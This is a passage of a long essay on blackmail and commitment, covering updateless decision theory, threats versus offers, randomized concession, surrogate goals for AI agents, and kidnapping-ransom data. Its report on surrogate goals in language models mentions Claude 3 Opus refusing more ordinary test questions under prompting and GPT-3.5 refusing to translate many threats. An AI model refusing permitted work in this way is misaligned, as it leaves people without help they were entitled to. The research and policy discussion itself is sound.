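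The mayor and the boss can't solve this problem just by learning more about each other before settling on a policy. If the mayor will pay once he learns that a particular boss has bound herself, she will make sure that he learns it. If nothing he learns can change his policy, he loses 100 whenever he meets a boss he was wrong about. Critics of updatelessness see this as a trade-off that no decision theory removes.

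Defenders answer that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn everything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. The critics accept this, but reply that the earlier self still has to decide which discoveries should change its behavior, using only the beliefs it has at that time. Two agents with different starting beliefs may decide differently and end up in the same conflict.

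*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a partial remedy. An agent that becomes aware of a new possibility revises its starting beliefs to include it, then asks again which commitment would have been best. Suppose the mayor settled on refusing before it occurred to him that a blackmailer might hypnotize herself. On seeing the video, he would ask how common he should have expected such bosses to be and how many of them his refusal would have discouraged, rather than reason from the fact that this boss is bound. He would still refuse if he concluded that 5 per cent would threaten him regardless, but not if he concluded that 20 per cent would. This saves him from commitments he made in ignorance, but not from a boss who started with different beliefs.

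### Two programs that each wait for the other

Some people argue that blackmail and refusal are formally symmetrical, because each side wants its own behavior to be fixed so that the other has to adapt. A theory based only on this structure can't favor the mayor, since the same reasoning would favor the boss if someone swapped the labels.

The argument is easiest to follow if the boss and the mayor are programs that can run each other. Each can have a fixed response or one that depends on the other's:

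| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens only if he would pay | Always refuses | No threat |
| Always threatens | Pays only if she would threaten | She threatens, he pays |
| Always threatens | Always refuses | She threatens, he refuses |
| Threatens only if he would pay | Pays only if she would threaten | The programs never finish |

In the last case, the boss's program runs the mayor's to find out whether he would pay, but his program runs hers to find out whether she would threaten, so the simulations never end. More computing power wouldn't help, because the question has two consistent answers. Either he refuses and she makes no threat, or he pays and she threatens. In both, each has responded correctly to the other, so the mayor's game still has the two stable outcomes it started with. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a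 more general form of this difficulty, in which commitments can depend on other commitments, so the set of possible commitments is recursive and may be infinite.

*The Blackmail Equation* avoids the loop by giving one side an advantage. The baron works out how the countess would respond to each of his tactics, and she treats whichever tactic he picks as fixed. She would pay only if he were committed to exposing the affair unless she paid, so he picks that tactic and gains 10 at her expense. They can't both have this advantage, because each would have to be right that the other takes their choice as given. The post doesn't say that the blackmailer always has it.

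A programmer could also end the loop by limiting how many layers deep the simulations go. Suppose that when a program reaches its limit, the boss's defaults to threatening and the mayor's to refusing. If the mayor's limit is lower, every chain of simulations ends with a simulated mayor who refuses. The simulated boss one layer up therefore makes no threat, the mayor above her refuses, and so on up to the real pair. If the boss's limit is lower, the chains end with a simulated threat, and the real mayor pays. As in a commitment race, the advantage goes to the side that does less reasoning.

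The outcome can be worse when both programs have the same simulation limit. If both stop after two layers, the boss simulates a mayor who simulates a boss who threatens by default. That simulated mayor pays, so the real boss threatens. The real mayor simulates a boss who simulates a mayor who refuses by default. That simulated boss makes no threat, so the real mayor refuses. The mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1, although both programs were written to avoid this outcome.

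The symmetry argument is right that the structure of commitment doesn't favor refusal, but other features of real cases can. In the baron's case, successful blackmail moves 10 from one person to another. Someone equally likely to be a blackmailer or a victim gains nothing on average when such threats succeed, and loses whenever one goes wrong. People in that position share a reason to settle on refusing. A crime boss whom nobody can blackmail has no such reason, so this consideration is weakest where power is most unequal.

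Yudkowsky's distinction between offers and threats also breaks the symmetry, if agents can agree on it. On this view the boss is making a threat, while the mayor is only trying to keep what he would have had if she had left him alone. But agents can disagree about what would have happened otherwise, as the partners disagreed about fair shares.

### Unresponsive by choice

Whether refusing can prevent a threat from someone who ignores refusals depends on why she ignores them. FAWS suggests that the countess should refuse anyone who would leave her alone if she were certain to refuse. She should give in to those who would threaten her even then, unless they, or someone else, deliberately made them that way in order to exploit this exception. For the mayor, the possibilities are roughly these:

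| Why the boss would threaten a known refuser | Can a policy of refusing prevent it? |
|---|---|
| She bound herself because she expected mayors to give in | Yes, if she could foresee his refusal before she bound herself |
| Her gang had a hypnotist bind her, expecting mayors to give in | Yes, if the gang could foresee it |
| She bound herself without knowing who the mayor would be | Only if enough mayors refuse to change what she expects of them |
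| She enjoys ruining mayors and doesn't care about the money | No |

In the first two cases, someone did respond to a forecast, but at an earlier stage. The forecast was about whether the mayor would refuse a boss who had already bound herself, which is a harder question than whether he would refuse an ordinary threat. If a mayor is known to refuse ordinary threats but give in to hypnotized bosses, bosses have a reason to get hypnotized.

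Carl pays in all four cases if he is still free to choose when the video arrives, because by then the boss will threaten him whatever he does. Fiona refuses in the first two cases if the forecasts were accurate enough. In the third, she refuses only if her decision is tied closely enough to other mayors' decisions. She pays in the fourth, as she would pay a blackmailer who chose victims by eye color.

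However, if Fiona pays people who can't help threatening her, as in the fourth case, other blackmailers will try to look as if they can't help it, or arrange to make it true. Gustafsson (2022), in *Bentham's Mugging*, describes a mugger who exploits this kind of exception. He threatens to cut off his own finger unless the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham gives him ten pounds. Bentham cares about everyone's welfare, so he pays. When they meet again, Bentham has changed his theory several times, and he settles on ignoring any harm that people can still avoid themselves. The mugger checks that this rule doesn't cover harm that people could have avoided in the past. He then makes an unalterable arrangement with a thug, who will cut off the finger unless Bentham pays.

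Bentham's rule fails because it depends only on whether the mugger can stop now. FAWS's rule also depends on how he became unable to stop, so it would cover the thug. Bentham ends up with a broader rule against doing anything that would leave him open to blatant muggings, threats or blackmail, and the mugger doesn't get his money. The mugger complains that this rule is vague and ad hoc, which is fair.

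FAWS's rule requires the victim to know the blackmailer's history, which is often impossible. A boss who bound herself for profit can claim that she has always been spiteful. Some cases also fall in between, such as a boss who never chose her violent temper but has never tried to control it, because she profits from it. If the mayor can't tell the types apart, he has to treat them all alike, and whether he should refuse depends on how many of them his refusal would discourage.

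The threats a refuser receives are a poor guide to that number. Suppose 100 bosses could threaten the mayor and his successors over many years. Five are spiteful, and the other 95 would bind themselves if they expected to profit. If the mayors are known to pay bosses who bind themselves, all 100 threaten them, and the mayors lose 1,000 in total. If the mayors are known to refuse, only the five spiteful bosses threaten them, and they lose 500. Every threat they receive then comes from a boss no policy could have deterred, so refusing looks pointless each time, even though it has halved their losses.

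## Alternatives to refusing every threat

So far, the mayor has always been able to recognize a threat. In practice this is harder, because much ordinary bargaining has the same form as a threat. One side names a price and says what it will do if the other doesn't pay. A mayor who rejected every conditional demand would be safe from blackmail, but he also couldn't hire a builder, who will work only if he is paid.

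Ginsburg and Shechtman complain in *Blackmail* that legal writers also have no definition that separates blackmail from lawful threats in economic bargaining. For example, a key employee can lawfully threaten to quit unless he gets a raise, even if he waits until losing him would hurt his employer most.

### Telling threats from offers

*Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong 2013) compares a baron who threatens to expose his affair with a countess by publishing their letters with the owner of a rare object who offers it to a collector at a high fixed price. Armstrong wanted a decision theory that would resist the baron's threat but still trade with the owner, but he couldn't formalize the difference between the two cases.

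In the discussion under the post, Vladimir Nesov recalls his earlier suggestion that "blackmail" is just how it feels to have concluded that one shouldn't cooperate. If he is right, the advice never to give in to blackmail offers little guidance, because people would use the word only after some part of their mind had worked out that they should refuse, and the advice doesn't include a way to work that out. A person may be able to rely on intuition, but someone programming an agent has to specify the rule.

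Richard Kennaway, another commenter, proposes comparing the result of resisting with how things stood before the threat or offer was made, the same test that identified the mayor's case as blackmail. The countess ends up worse off if she resists, while a collector who turns down the offer is where he started. Armstrong replies that people rarely agree on how things stood. A government can tell a shopkeeper to pay his taxes so that the police will protect his shop, or to pay them so that the police won't smash it up. Armstrong thinks the two demands offer the same pair of outcomes and differ only in the assumed starting point. Kennaway thinks the starting point is nearly always an obvious fact. Nesov gives the counterexample of a house with a landslide already heading towards it, where things were getting worse before anyone began to negotiate.

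Much like FAWS, Yudkowsky, who also joined the discussion, asks whether the other side would still make its move if it knew that the victim ignored such moves. Publishing the letters would hurt the baron too, so he wouldn't threaten a countess who ignored threats. His demand is therefore blackmail, and on Yudkowsky's view it would still be blackmail if he wanted only an evening of her company.

This question is less useful when a wife tells her husband that she will divorce him unless he gives up his job abroad. If she would leave even if she knew he would ignore her, she is only telling him what will happen, and if he refuses on principle, he loses a marriage they both would have preferred to save. If she would stay, she is making a threat. She would say the same thing in both cases, and if she wants to stay, she has every reason to look ready to leave. The husband therefore has to judge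 her motives, just as a victim who follows FAWS's rule has to judge how a blackmailer came to be bound.

Armstrong's hardest case is a bauble that can save a civilization from certain destruction. Its owner binds himself to reject any price below 99.9 per cent of everything the civilization has, which would leave about one person in a thousand alive. By Kennaway's test this is an offer, since without the owner everyone would have died. By Yudkowsky's test it looks like a threat, because an owner who knew that buyers ignored such demands would have asked for less. But by that test, a shopkeeper who asks for more than the lowest price he would accept is also making a threat. Oscar Cunningham encountered the same problem with a similar definition, which counts a commitment as blackmail if it makes the other person wish he had visibly committed beforehand not to give in. Armstrong answered that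 this definition covered every example he had come up with.

Cunningham then suggested treating both of Armstrong's cases as disputes about how to divide a gain. If the owner values the rare object at £9 and the collector values it at £1,000, a sale creates £991 for them to share, and no particular division stands out. But in the blackmail case, the mayor gains 100 and the crime boss gains 1 if she leaves him alone instead of publishing, so the natural division is for each to keep that gain. If she demands 10, she is asking for part of his share. A rule of insisting on a fair share would therefore reject blackmail and still permit trade.

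The rule depends on people agreeing about what is fair, or at least about which division is natural. When firefighters strike, for example, the union and the city may each accuse the other of holding the public to ransom. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has a general solution to fair division. He sees the bauble as an instance of this problem and suspects that it shares some structure with blackmail, because in both a player who moves first can exploit a CDT agent.

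### Paying some of the time

Economists study unfair divisions with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a way to split $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who would accept any positive amount gets $1 from a proposer who can predict him. He does better by rejecting everything below $5, because the proposer's best offer is then $5. But if she offers $4 anyway, perhaps because she thinks she deserves more, both get nothing.

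A more forgiving responder accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that making it doesn't pay. If the proposer offers $4, she would keep $6, so he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. On average she then gets slightly less than the $5 she could have had by splitting the money equally. The responder works out the other probabilities in the same way:

| Offer | Proposer would keep | Responder accepts just under | Responder's average |
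|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

The proposer still has no reason to offer less than $5, but the responder no longer always ends up with nothing when she does. The rule also makes honest disagreements less destructive. If one of the two partners who each claimed 60 out of 100 proposes to keep 60, and the other thinks she deserves only 40, he can accept with a probability just under two-thirds. They then fight about one time in three, and the proposer still gains nothing by inflating her claim. Likewise, if half is a fair price for the bauble, the buyer should accept the demand for 99.9 per cent about half the time.

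In blackmail, the aim is to prevent the threat, and the boss gets 0 if she makes none. The mayor therefore needs to keep the probability of paying below her threshold of *c*/(*g* + *c*), so that a threat brings her less than 0 on average.

This threshold is so high in Mechanical Blackmail that the victim can pay nearly every time. If he refuses 0.1 per cent of the time, the blackmailer expects to collect $999 and lose $1,000, so she does better to leave him alone. If she sends him a letter by mistake, he loses about $2,000 on average, half from paying and half from the small chance that he refuses. He would lose $1,000,000 if he always refused.

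At a false alarm rate of 0.11 per cent, where Fiona would otherwise pay $1,000, randomizing would cut her average loss to $2.20.

The crime boss is a less favorable opponent. The mayor must refuse her more than 20 times in 21, and he then loses 95.7 instead of 100 from each of her mistakes. The table compares these cases with Alice's button, which destroys $10,000 of Bob's money, and the market-crashing virus in Counterfactual Blackmail. Its last two columns show the false alarm rate above which the victim would do better to pay every time, assuming that the blackmailer threatens everyone who always pays.

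| Case | Pays just under | Average loss from a mistaken threat | Limit if he always refuses | Limit if he randomizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime boss | 4.8% | 95.7 | 10% | 10.4% |
| Alice's button | 33% | $7,000 | 10% | 14% |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | 60% | $120 million | 67% | 83% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 99.9% | $2,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

For this to work, the blackmailer has to know the probability of refusal fairly precisely. Suppose she watches a program that refuses 0.1 per cent of the time respond to 500 demands. There is a 61 per cent chance that it pays every time, in which case she may conclude that it always pays. The victim can guard against this by refusing more often than he needs to. If he refuses 1 per cent of the time, 500 demands will almost certainly include a refusal, and a mistaken threat costs him about $11,000, which is still far below $1,000,000.

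Randomizing also works only if the blackmailer can't foresee the draw. If she can, she sends the letter only when the result will be "pay", and the victim is hardly better off than someone who always pays. Dice rolled after the letter arrives would be safer than a random number generator whose starting value she can copy along with the rest of the victim's code. The blackmailer in the original Mechanical Blackmail predicts her victim perfectly, so randomizing helps against her only if she can't predict the dice as well.

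The victim needs information too, because he can't calculate the threshold without estimating what the blackmailer would gain and lose. She wants him to overestimate her losses. If the boss convinces the mayor that she would lose 20 instead of 1 from a refusal, he will pay almost half the time, and she can expect to gain about 9.5 from each threat. A victim who knows nothing about the blackmailer's payoffs should refuse every time.

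Supporters of random payment would use the same probabilities against a blackmailer who has already bound herself. Suppose that in a game of chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If they crash, each loses 100, and if both swerve, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each of them 2 on average. If one driver throws out her steering wheel instead, the other can swerve 97 per cent of the time. She then averages 1.85, which is less than she would have got from the coin toss. He loses about 4 on average, whereas he would lose 100 if he never gave way. He also doesn't need to find out why she can't turn, as he would under FAWS's rule.

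Unlike Fiona, Carl would need a device that both rolls the dice and controls the money, because without one he would pay no matter what the dice showed.

### Giving the blackmailer a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a harmless substitute aim given to an agent so that adversaries threaten it instead of what the agent's principal cares about. It changes what the victim loses by refusing, but not how likely the victim is to give in. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did at the center in 2016, and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

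In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand her money by threatening to kill her. She changes her own goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over the money, because the sphere horrifies her. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he only makes the sphere, and she stays alive.

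People can't easily change what they care about, but they can hand decisions to an agent and choose what the agent cares about. Suppose the mayor's agent considers it just as bad for the boss to burn some of her own money as to publish the mayor's secret. Suppose also that carrying out either threat leaves the boss 1 worse off, and that the agent pays half the time. The boss then expects to gain 9.5 from either threat. The mayor loses 55 on average if she threatens to publish, but only 5 if she threatens to burn money, because burning it doesn't hurt him when the agent refuses to pay.

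The boss is no worse off, since her chance of payment and the cost of carrying out her threat stay the same. Baumann considers this an advantage over a commitment to refuse, which takes away her potential gain and so gives her a motive to punish people who make such commitments. The punishment would hit the victim's real goals, because he has no others when he decides whether to commit. It would also be a mistake to choose a substitute that made threats more attractive. Alice might receive more threats than before because making a platinum sphere, unlike murder, is legal. The ideal substitute is as easy to threaten as the real goal, and stays so as circumstances change, for example if platinum becomes cheaper.

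But if the agent cares equally about both, the boss has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate. The agent could also respond to a surrogate threat as it would to a real one that took slightly more resources to carry out. This would compensate a blackmailer who didn't fully trust the arrangement.

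The blackmailer has good reason to doubt that the surrogate goal is real. The mayor loses nothing when she burns money, so he would like his agent to ignore threats to burn it while appearing to fear them. If she suspects this, she will threaten to publish instead. A surrogate goal therefore has to be credible for much the same reason as a refusal. Baumann notes that if Bob doesn't believe Alice has a surrogate goal, she is at least no worse off, since she still responds to threats against her life as she did before. But once she has the goal, she would rather keep it secret, because telling people about it invites threats against it. It is therefore easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. An AI system could have the surrogate goal from the start, and a blackmailer might be able to check by running a copy of the system.

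The mayor might also be tempted to have his agent refuse more often, now that refusals are harmless. The boss would then gain less from surrogate threats than she did from real ones, and would have reason to reject the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One condition it considers is that the agent demand no more than it would have if it had known the other side would not take part. Meeting this condition may require adopting a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that an agent with something to lose decides how hard to bargain.

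The choice of surrogate goal also raises problems. If Alice chose "prevent murder", Bob could target both of her goals at once by threatening to kill her. If she cared only whether a sphere existed, he might add a death threat to raise the stakes, so Baumann suggests that she care about its size. She could avoid distorting her everyday choices by caring only about spheres made to carry out a threat, but then she would have to distinguish threats from trade, the same difficulty she faces in refusing every threat. In the follow-up post *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

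Some blackmailers won't accept a substitute. A boss who enjoys ruining mayors gets nothing from burning her own money. An extorter with twenty victims may prefer to harm one of them visibly, because burning money would not frighten the other nineteen, who have no surrogate goal. Baumann raises the related problem that Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on them too, while a threat to build her sphere puts pressure only on her.

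### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

Surrogate goals are a special case of what *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if this is guaranteed no matter how the players' representatives would have played the original game, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

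Their main example is a desert with large oil reserves between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if both hold back, they get 1 each. Either country could send only its leader to make the claim, but an unarmed country gets −5 against an armed one, so neither would normally do this.

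The two governments can instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between two visiting leaders as a war. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before. If they would have gone to war in the original game, they now send two leaders to the desert, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Each government makes its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed neighbor.

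Suppose, for example, that each commission would have sent an army to claim the desert one time in four, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium. War would have broken out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the governments don't need to know these probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the commissions never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games alike if they differ only in labels and the scale of the payoffs.

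The assumption about similar games may fail if a commission is bolder when it knows no soldiers will die. The governments can reduce this risk by paying the commissioners as if a clash between leaders were a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer also acknowledge that labels and context sometimes affect how people play.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), players settle a dispute with a symbolic game and bind themselves to act on its result. In the paper's version of chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver can also concede completely, which gives her 0 and the other driver 8. She would never normally do this, because swerving is always better for her. But by combining this option with side payments, the drivers can make every outcome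 of the symbolic game worth half its original value plus 2.5. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves still gets 5, but the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1. A symbolic crash gives each driver −2 on average instead of −9, because it leads to a real crash only 5 times in 12. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger.

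### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

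Some models seemed inclined to refuse every threat, which would have made the test trivial because they would already treat ordinary and pointless threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Before the test, Oesterheld and colleagues therefore rewrote the basic instructions until the models' responses varied between scenarios and the models mostly ignored pointless threats.

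They then compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** the model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on examples teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
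- **Three steps with trained translation:** the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

The separate conversations serve the same purpose as keeping the mayor from interfering with his agent. A model may refuse more often if the conversation reveals that the threat is a surrogate, since nobody will really get hurt. The three-step method therefore shows the model that makes the decision only what looks like an ordinary threat.

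The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, followed closely by the three-step method, and simple prompting did much worse. This ranking was the same across the models, although the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also did poorly at the three-step method because it refused to translate so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

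Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own earlier responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the more capable GPT-4. The successful examples paired a surrogate threat with reasoning about an ordinary threat and never mentioned surrogate goals. The researchers had expected this mismatch to confuse the model, but it didn't.

A model with a surrogate goal might also start protecting money from fire when nobody is making threats. To check for this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning for other reasons, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. These are roughly how far each method changed the models' choices there:

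| Method | Change in behavior when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written-out reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Prompting, without written-out reasoning | Over 10% |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed responses to ordinary threats and had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores changed little. The researchers favor the three-step method overall because it imitates ordinary responses nearly as well as fine-tuning and has fewer side effects.

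All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems would do. The scenarios were also simple, since the model could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real restaurant owner might respond to a threat of damaging rumors by advertising, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

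The experiment tested only the victim's side. No blackmailer had to decide whether to believe the surrogate goal was real, or whether to threaten it instead of the restaurant. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest later work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

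## What kidnapping and ransomware show

A government whose citizens are kidnapped faces the same choice as the mayor, and this has happened often enough to leave a record. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. In the game, the government also decides how much to spend on making kidnappings fail, since kidnappers without a hostage have nothing to bargain with.

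Suppose a gang has the crime boss's payoffs, gaining 20 if the government concedes and losing 1 if it refuses, but one in five of its kidnapping attempts fails before it has a hostage, and it loses 10 each time. The boss needed a 4.8 per cent chance of payment to gain from a threat. The gang needs nearly 17 per cent to gain from kidnapping, because its ransoms also have to cover the failed attempts. If the gang believes the government's pledge never to concede, it kidnaps nobody, and the government gains from the pledge as the mayor gained from his hypnosis.

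The pledge does much less if the gang also wants publicity. If news coverage is worth 3 to the gang whatever the government does, a 2.4 per cent chance of a concession is enough to make kidnapping worthwhile. If coverage is worth more than 3.5, the gang gains on average even when it is certain the government will refuse. The pledge then does not deter the gang, and the government has to rely on security.

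Doubt about whether the government will refuse has a similar effect. When coverage is worth 3, the government has to convince the gang that it would refuse more than 97 times in 100, and few governments have a record that good.

### Broken pledges

The American policy of making no concessions to kidnappers dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the kidnappers killed both Americans and a Belgian official. In a review for the RAND Corporation, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) describes how Nixon's answer to a reporter's question became general policy.

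In the best-known breach, in 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to press its allies in Lebanon to free American hostages. The kidnappers released individual hostages as the arms were delivered, but they also took more people, which Jenkins says gave them a "bank account" of hostages to trade. The sales became public in late 1986, so any later kidnapper could know that the government had secretly broken its public promise.

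More often, the United States kept its pledge while somebody else conceded. In 1985, hijackers who had forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners held by Israel. Israel released some of them during the negotiations, saying the release was unrelated, and 700 more after the hostages were freed. The United States also lets families and companies pay ransoms, although it advises them not to. These payments work like the cash that the mayor left with his sister, because the kidnapper still gets something even though the government's refusal is genuine.

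People may suspect a deal even when a government refuses to make one and nobody undermines the refusal. In 2014, Qatar negotiated the release of Peter Theo Curtis, an American journalist whom al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate had held for 22 months. His family and both governments denied that anyone had paid, but Qatar had reportedly brokered ransoms for European hostages, and many people assumed that the kidnappers had got something for him. A kidnapper who assumed the same would overestimate the chance of payment under American policy.

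### What concessions did to later kidnappings

In 2012, David Cohen, an American Treasury official, said that kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take American or British hostages because they knew they would get no ransom. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested this claim on kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. It compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which both advertise a policy of paying no ransoms; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries that reportedly pay (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). Eight of the ten also belong to the European Union, so the last two groups share many cases.

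Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers obtained a concession from someone:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. The model treats kidnappings as random events with an average monthly rate, and estimates how that rate varies with factors such as kidnappers' successes in negotiation. The changepoints are dates when the rate or its causes may shift. The researchers estimated these dates from the data, along with the model's other parameters, rather than choosing them in advance.

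They found that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period from 1978. According to Jenkins's account of the paper, concessions raised the median rate of kidnappings by 80 per cent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 per cent for the ten conceding countries after 2008. The 87 per cent is an estimate of the increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by mostly refusing concessions. It depends more heavily on the model because that increase didn't happen.

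Sandler summarized the result in a university press release, saying that each hostage a country recovers by giving in leads to roughly one more kidnapping (Horner, 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*).

The differences in the table are smaller than the stated policies suggest. A kidnapper who went by these records would expect a concession for about one in nine Americans and nearly one in four people from the ten countries. If she could hold any number of hostages, that difference would change whom she took only if she gained between about three and eight times as much from a concession as she lost from a refusal. If she gained more than that, as the crime boss does, she would benefit from taking hostages from either group. She would have a stronger reason to avoid Americans if she could hold only a few people and wanted the most profitable ones.

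Kidnappings may also follow concessions because a group that is growing stronger may win more concessions and take more hostages, even if neither causes the other. Jenkins mentions that some of the kidnappings after 2001 were by al-Qaeda's allies in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. The estimated changepoints can account for some of these shifts, but probably not all of them.

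### Who gets taken and who comes home

For *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), the Washington research institute New America compiled a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups had taken hostage since 2001. Of the American hostages, 43 per cent had died, remained captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19 per cent of all the Western hostages. Excluding cases with unknown outcomes, the figures were 28 and 12 per cent.

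The gap was widest among hostages of jihadist groups. These groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. In Syria, Islamic State released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe, while all four of its American hostages died.

New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken. The groups in the database took 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so relative to population, kidnappers took French people about three times as often as Americans, which seems to support Cohen. But they took Britons at about the same rate as French people, and Britain refuses to pay. A proper comparison would use the number of each country's citizens living or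 traveling where kidnappers operated, rather than its total population.

After a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau in 2010, France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in the database came after that raid. New America presents this as a harmful consequence of moving towards a no-concessions policy, but rescues are dangerous too, and several of these hostages died during raids or in reprisal for them.

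Jenkins also found little evidence that American policy deters kidnappers. He counted 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in a terrorism database kept at the University of Maryland. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s, with no clear pattern after the 1973 pledge. The average was about eight a year, so an effect would have to be large to stand out.

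Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it or may not care. Remote tribal groups and lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the kidnappings and probably knew nothing about the policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118, and Jenkins thinks most of these were criminal gangs who wanted cash and didn't care whether a government or a company paid. Other kidnappers wanted something from a different government, or wanted the attention that an American hostage brings.

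Kidnappings in South America around 1970 show that the effect of refusing demands depends heavily on the kidnappers' aims. Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. Further kidnappings followed, and the number of prisoners exchanged rose to 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused such demands, but the Tupamaro guerrillas continued to kidnap people, often for publicity and without demanding anything. Argentina's government refused too, so guerrillas there turned from officials to company executives. Ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

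By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had fallen in all three countries, whatever their policy. Jenkins attributes this to the often brutal destruction of the groups responsible. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. Both findings can be true, because a group can lose members and still be able to kidnap people.

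### How these findings can all be right

Brandt and colleagues estimated how kidnappings changed after concessions. New America compared how many people of each nationality were kidnapped, and Jenkins looked for a fall in kidnappings after a government announced a policy. Concessions could increase kidnappings without the increase appearing in either of the last two comparisons.

Suppose, for example, that concessions raised kidnappings of French citizens by 72 per cent. Without concessions, kidnappers would have taken about 83 French people instead of 143. Refusing would have spared about 60 people, but the comparison between countries would still suggest that it doesn't help, because both numbers are well below the 225 Americans. Sandler expects Americans to remain the most common target whatever their government does, because of the publicity they bring, but thinks kidnappers would take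 even more of them if the government paid.

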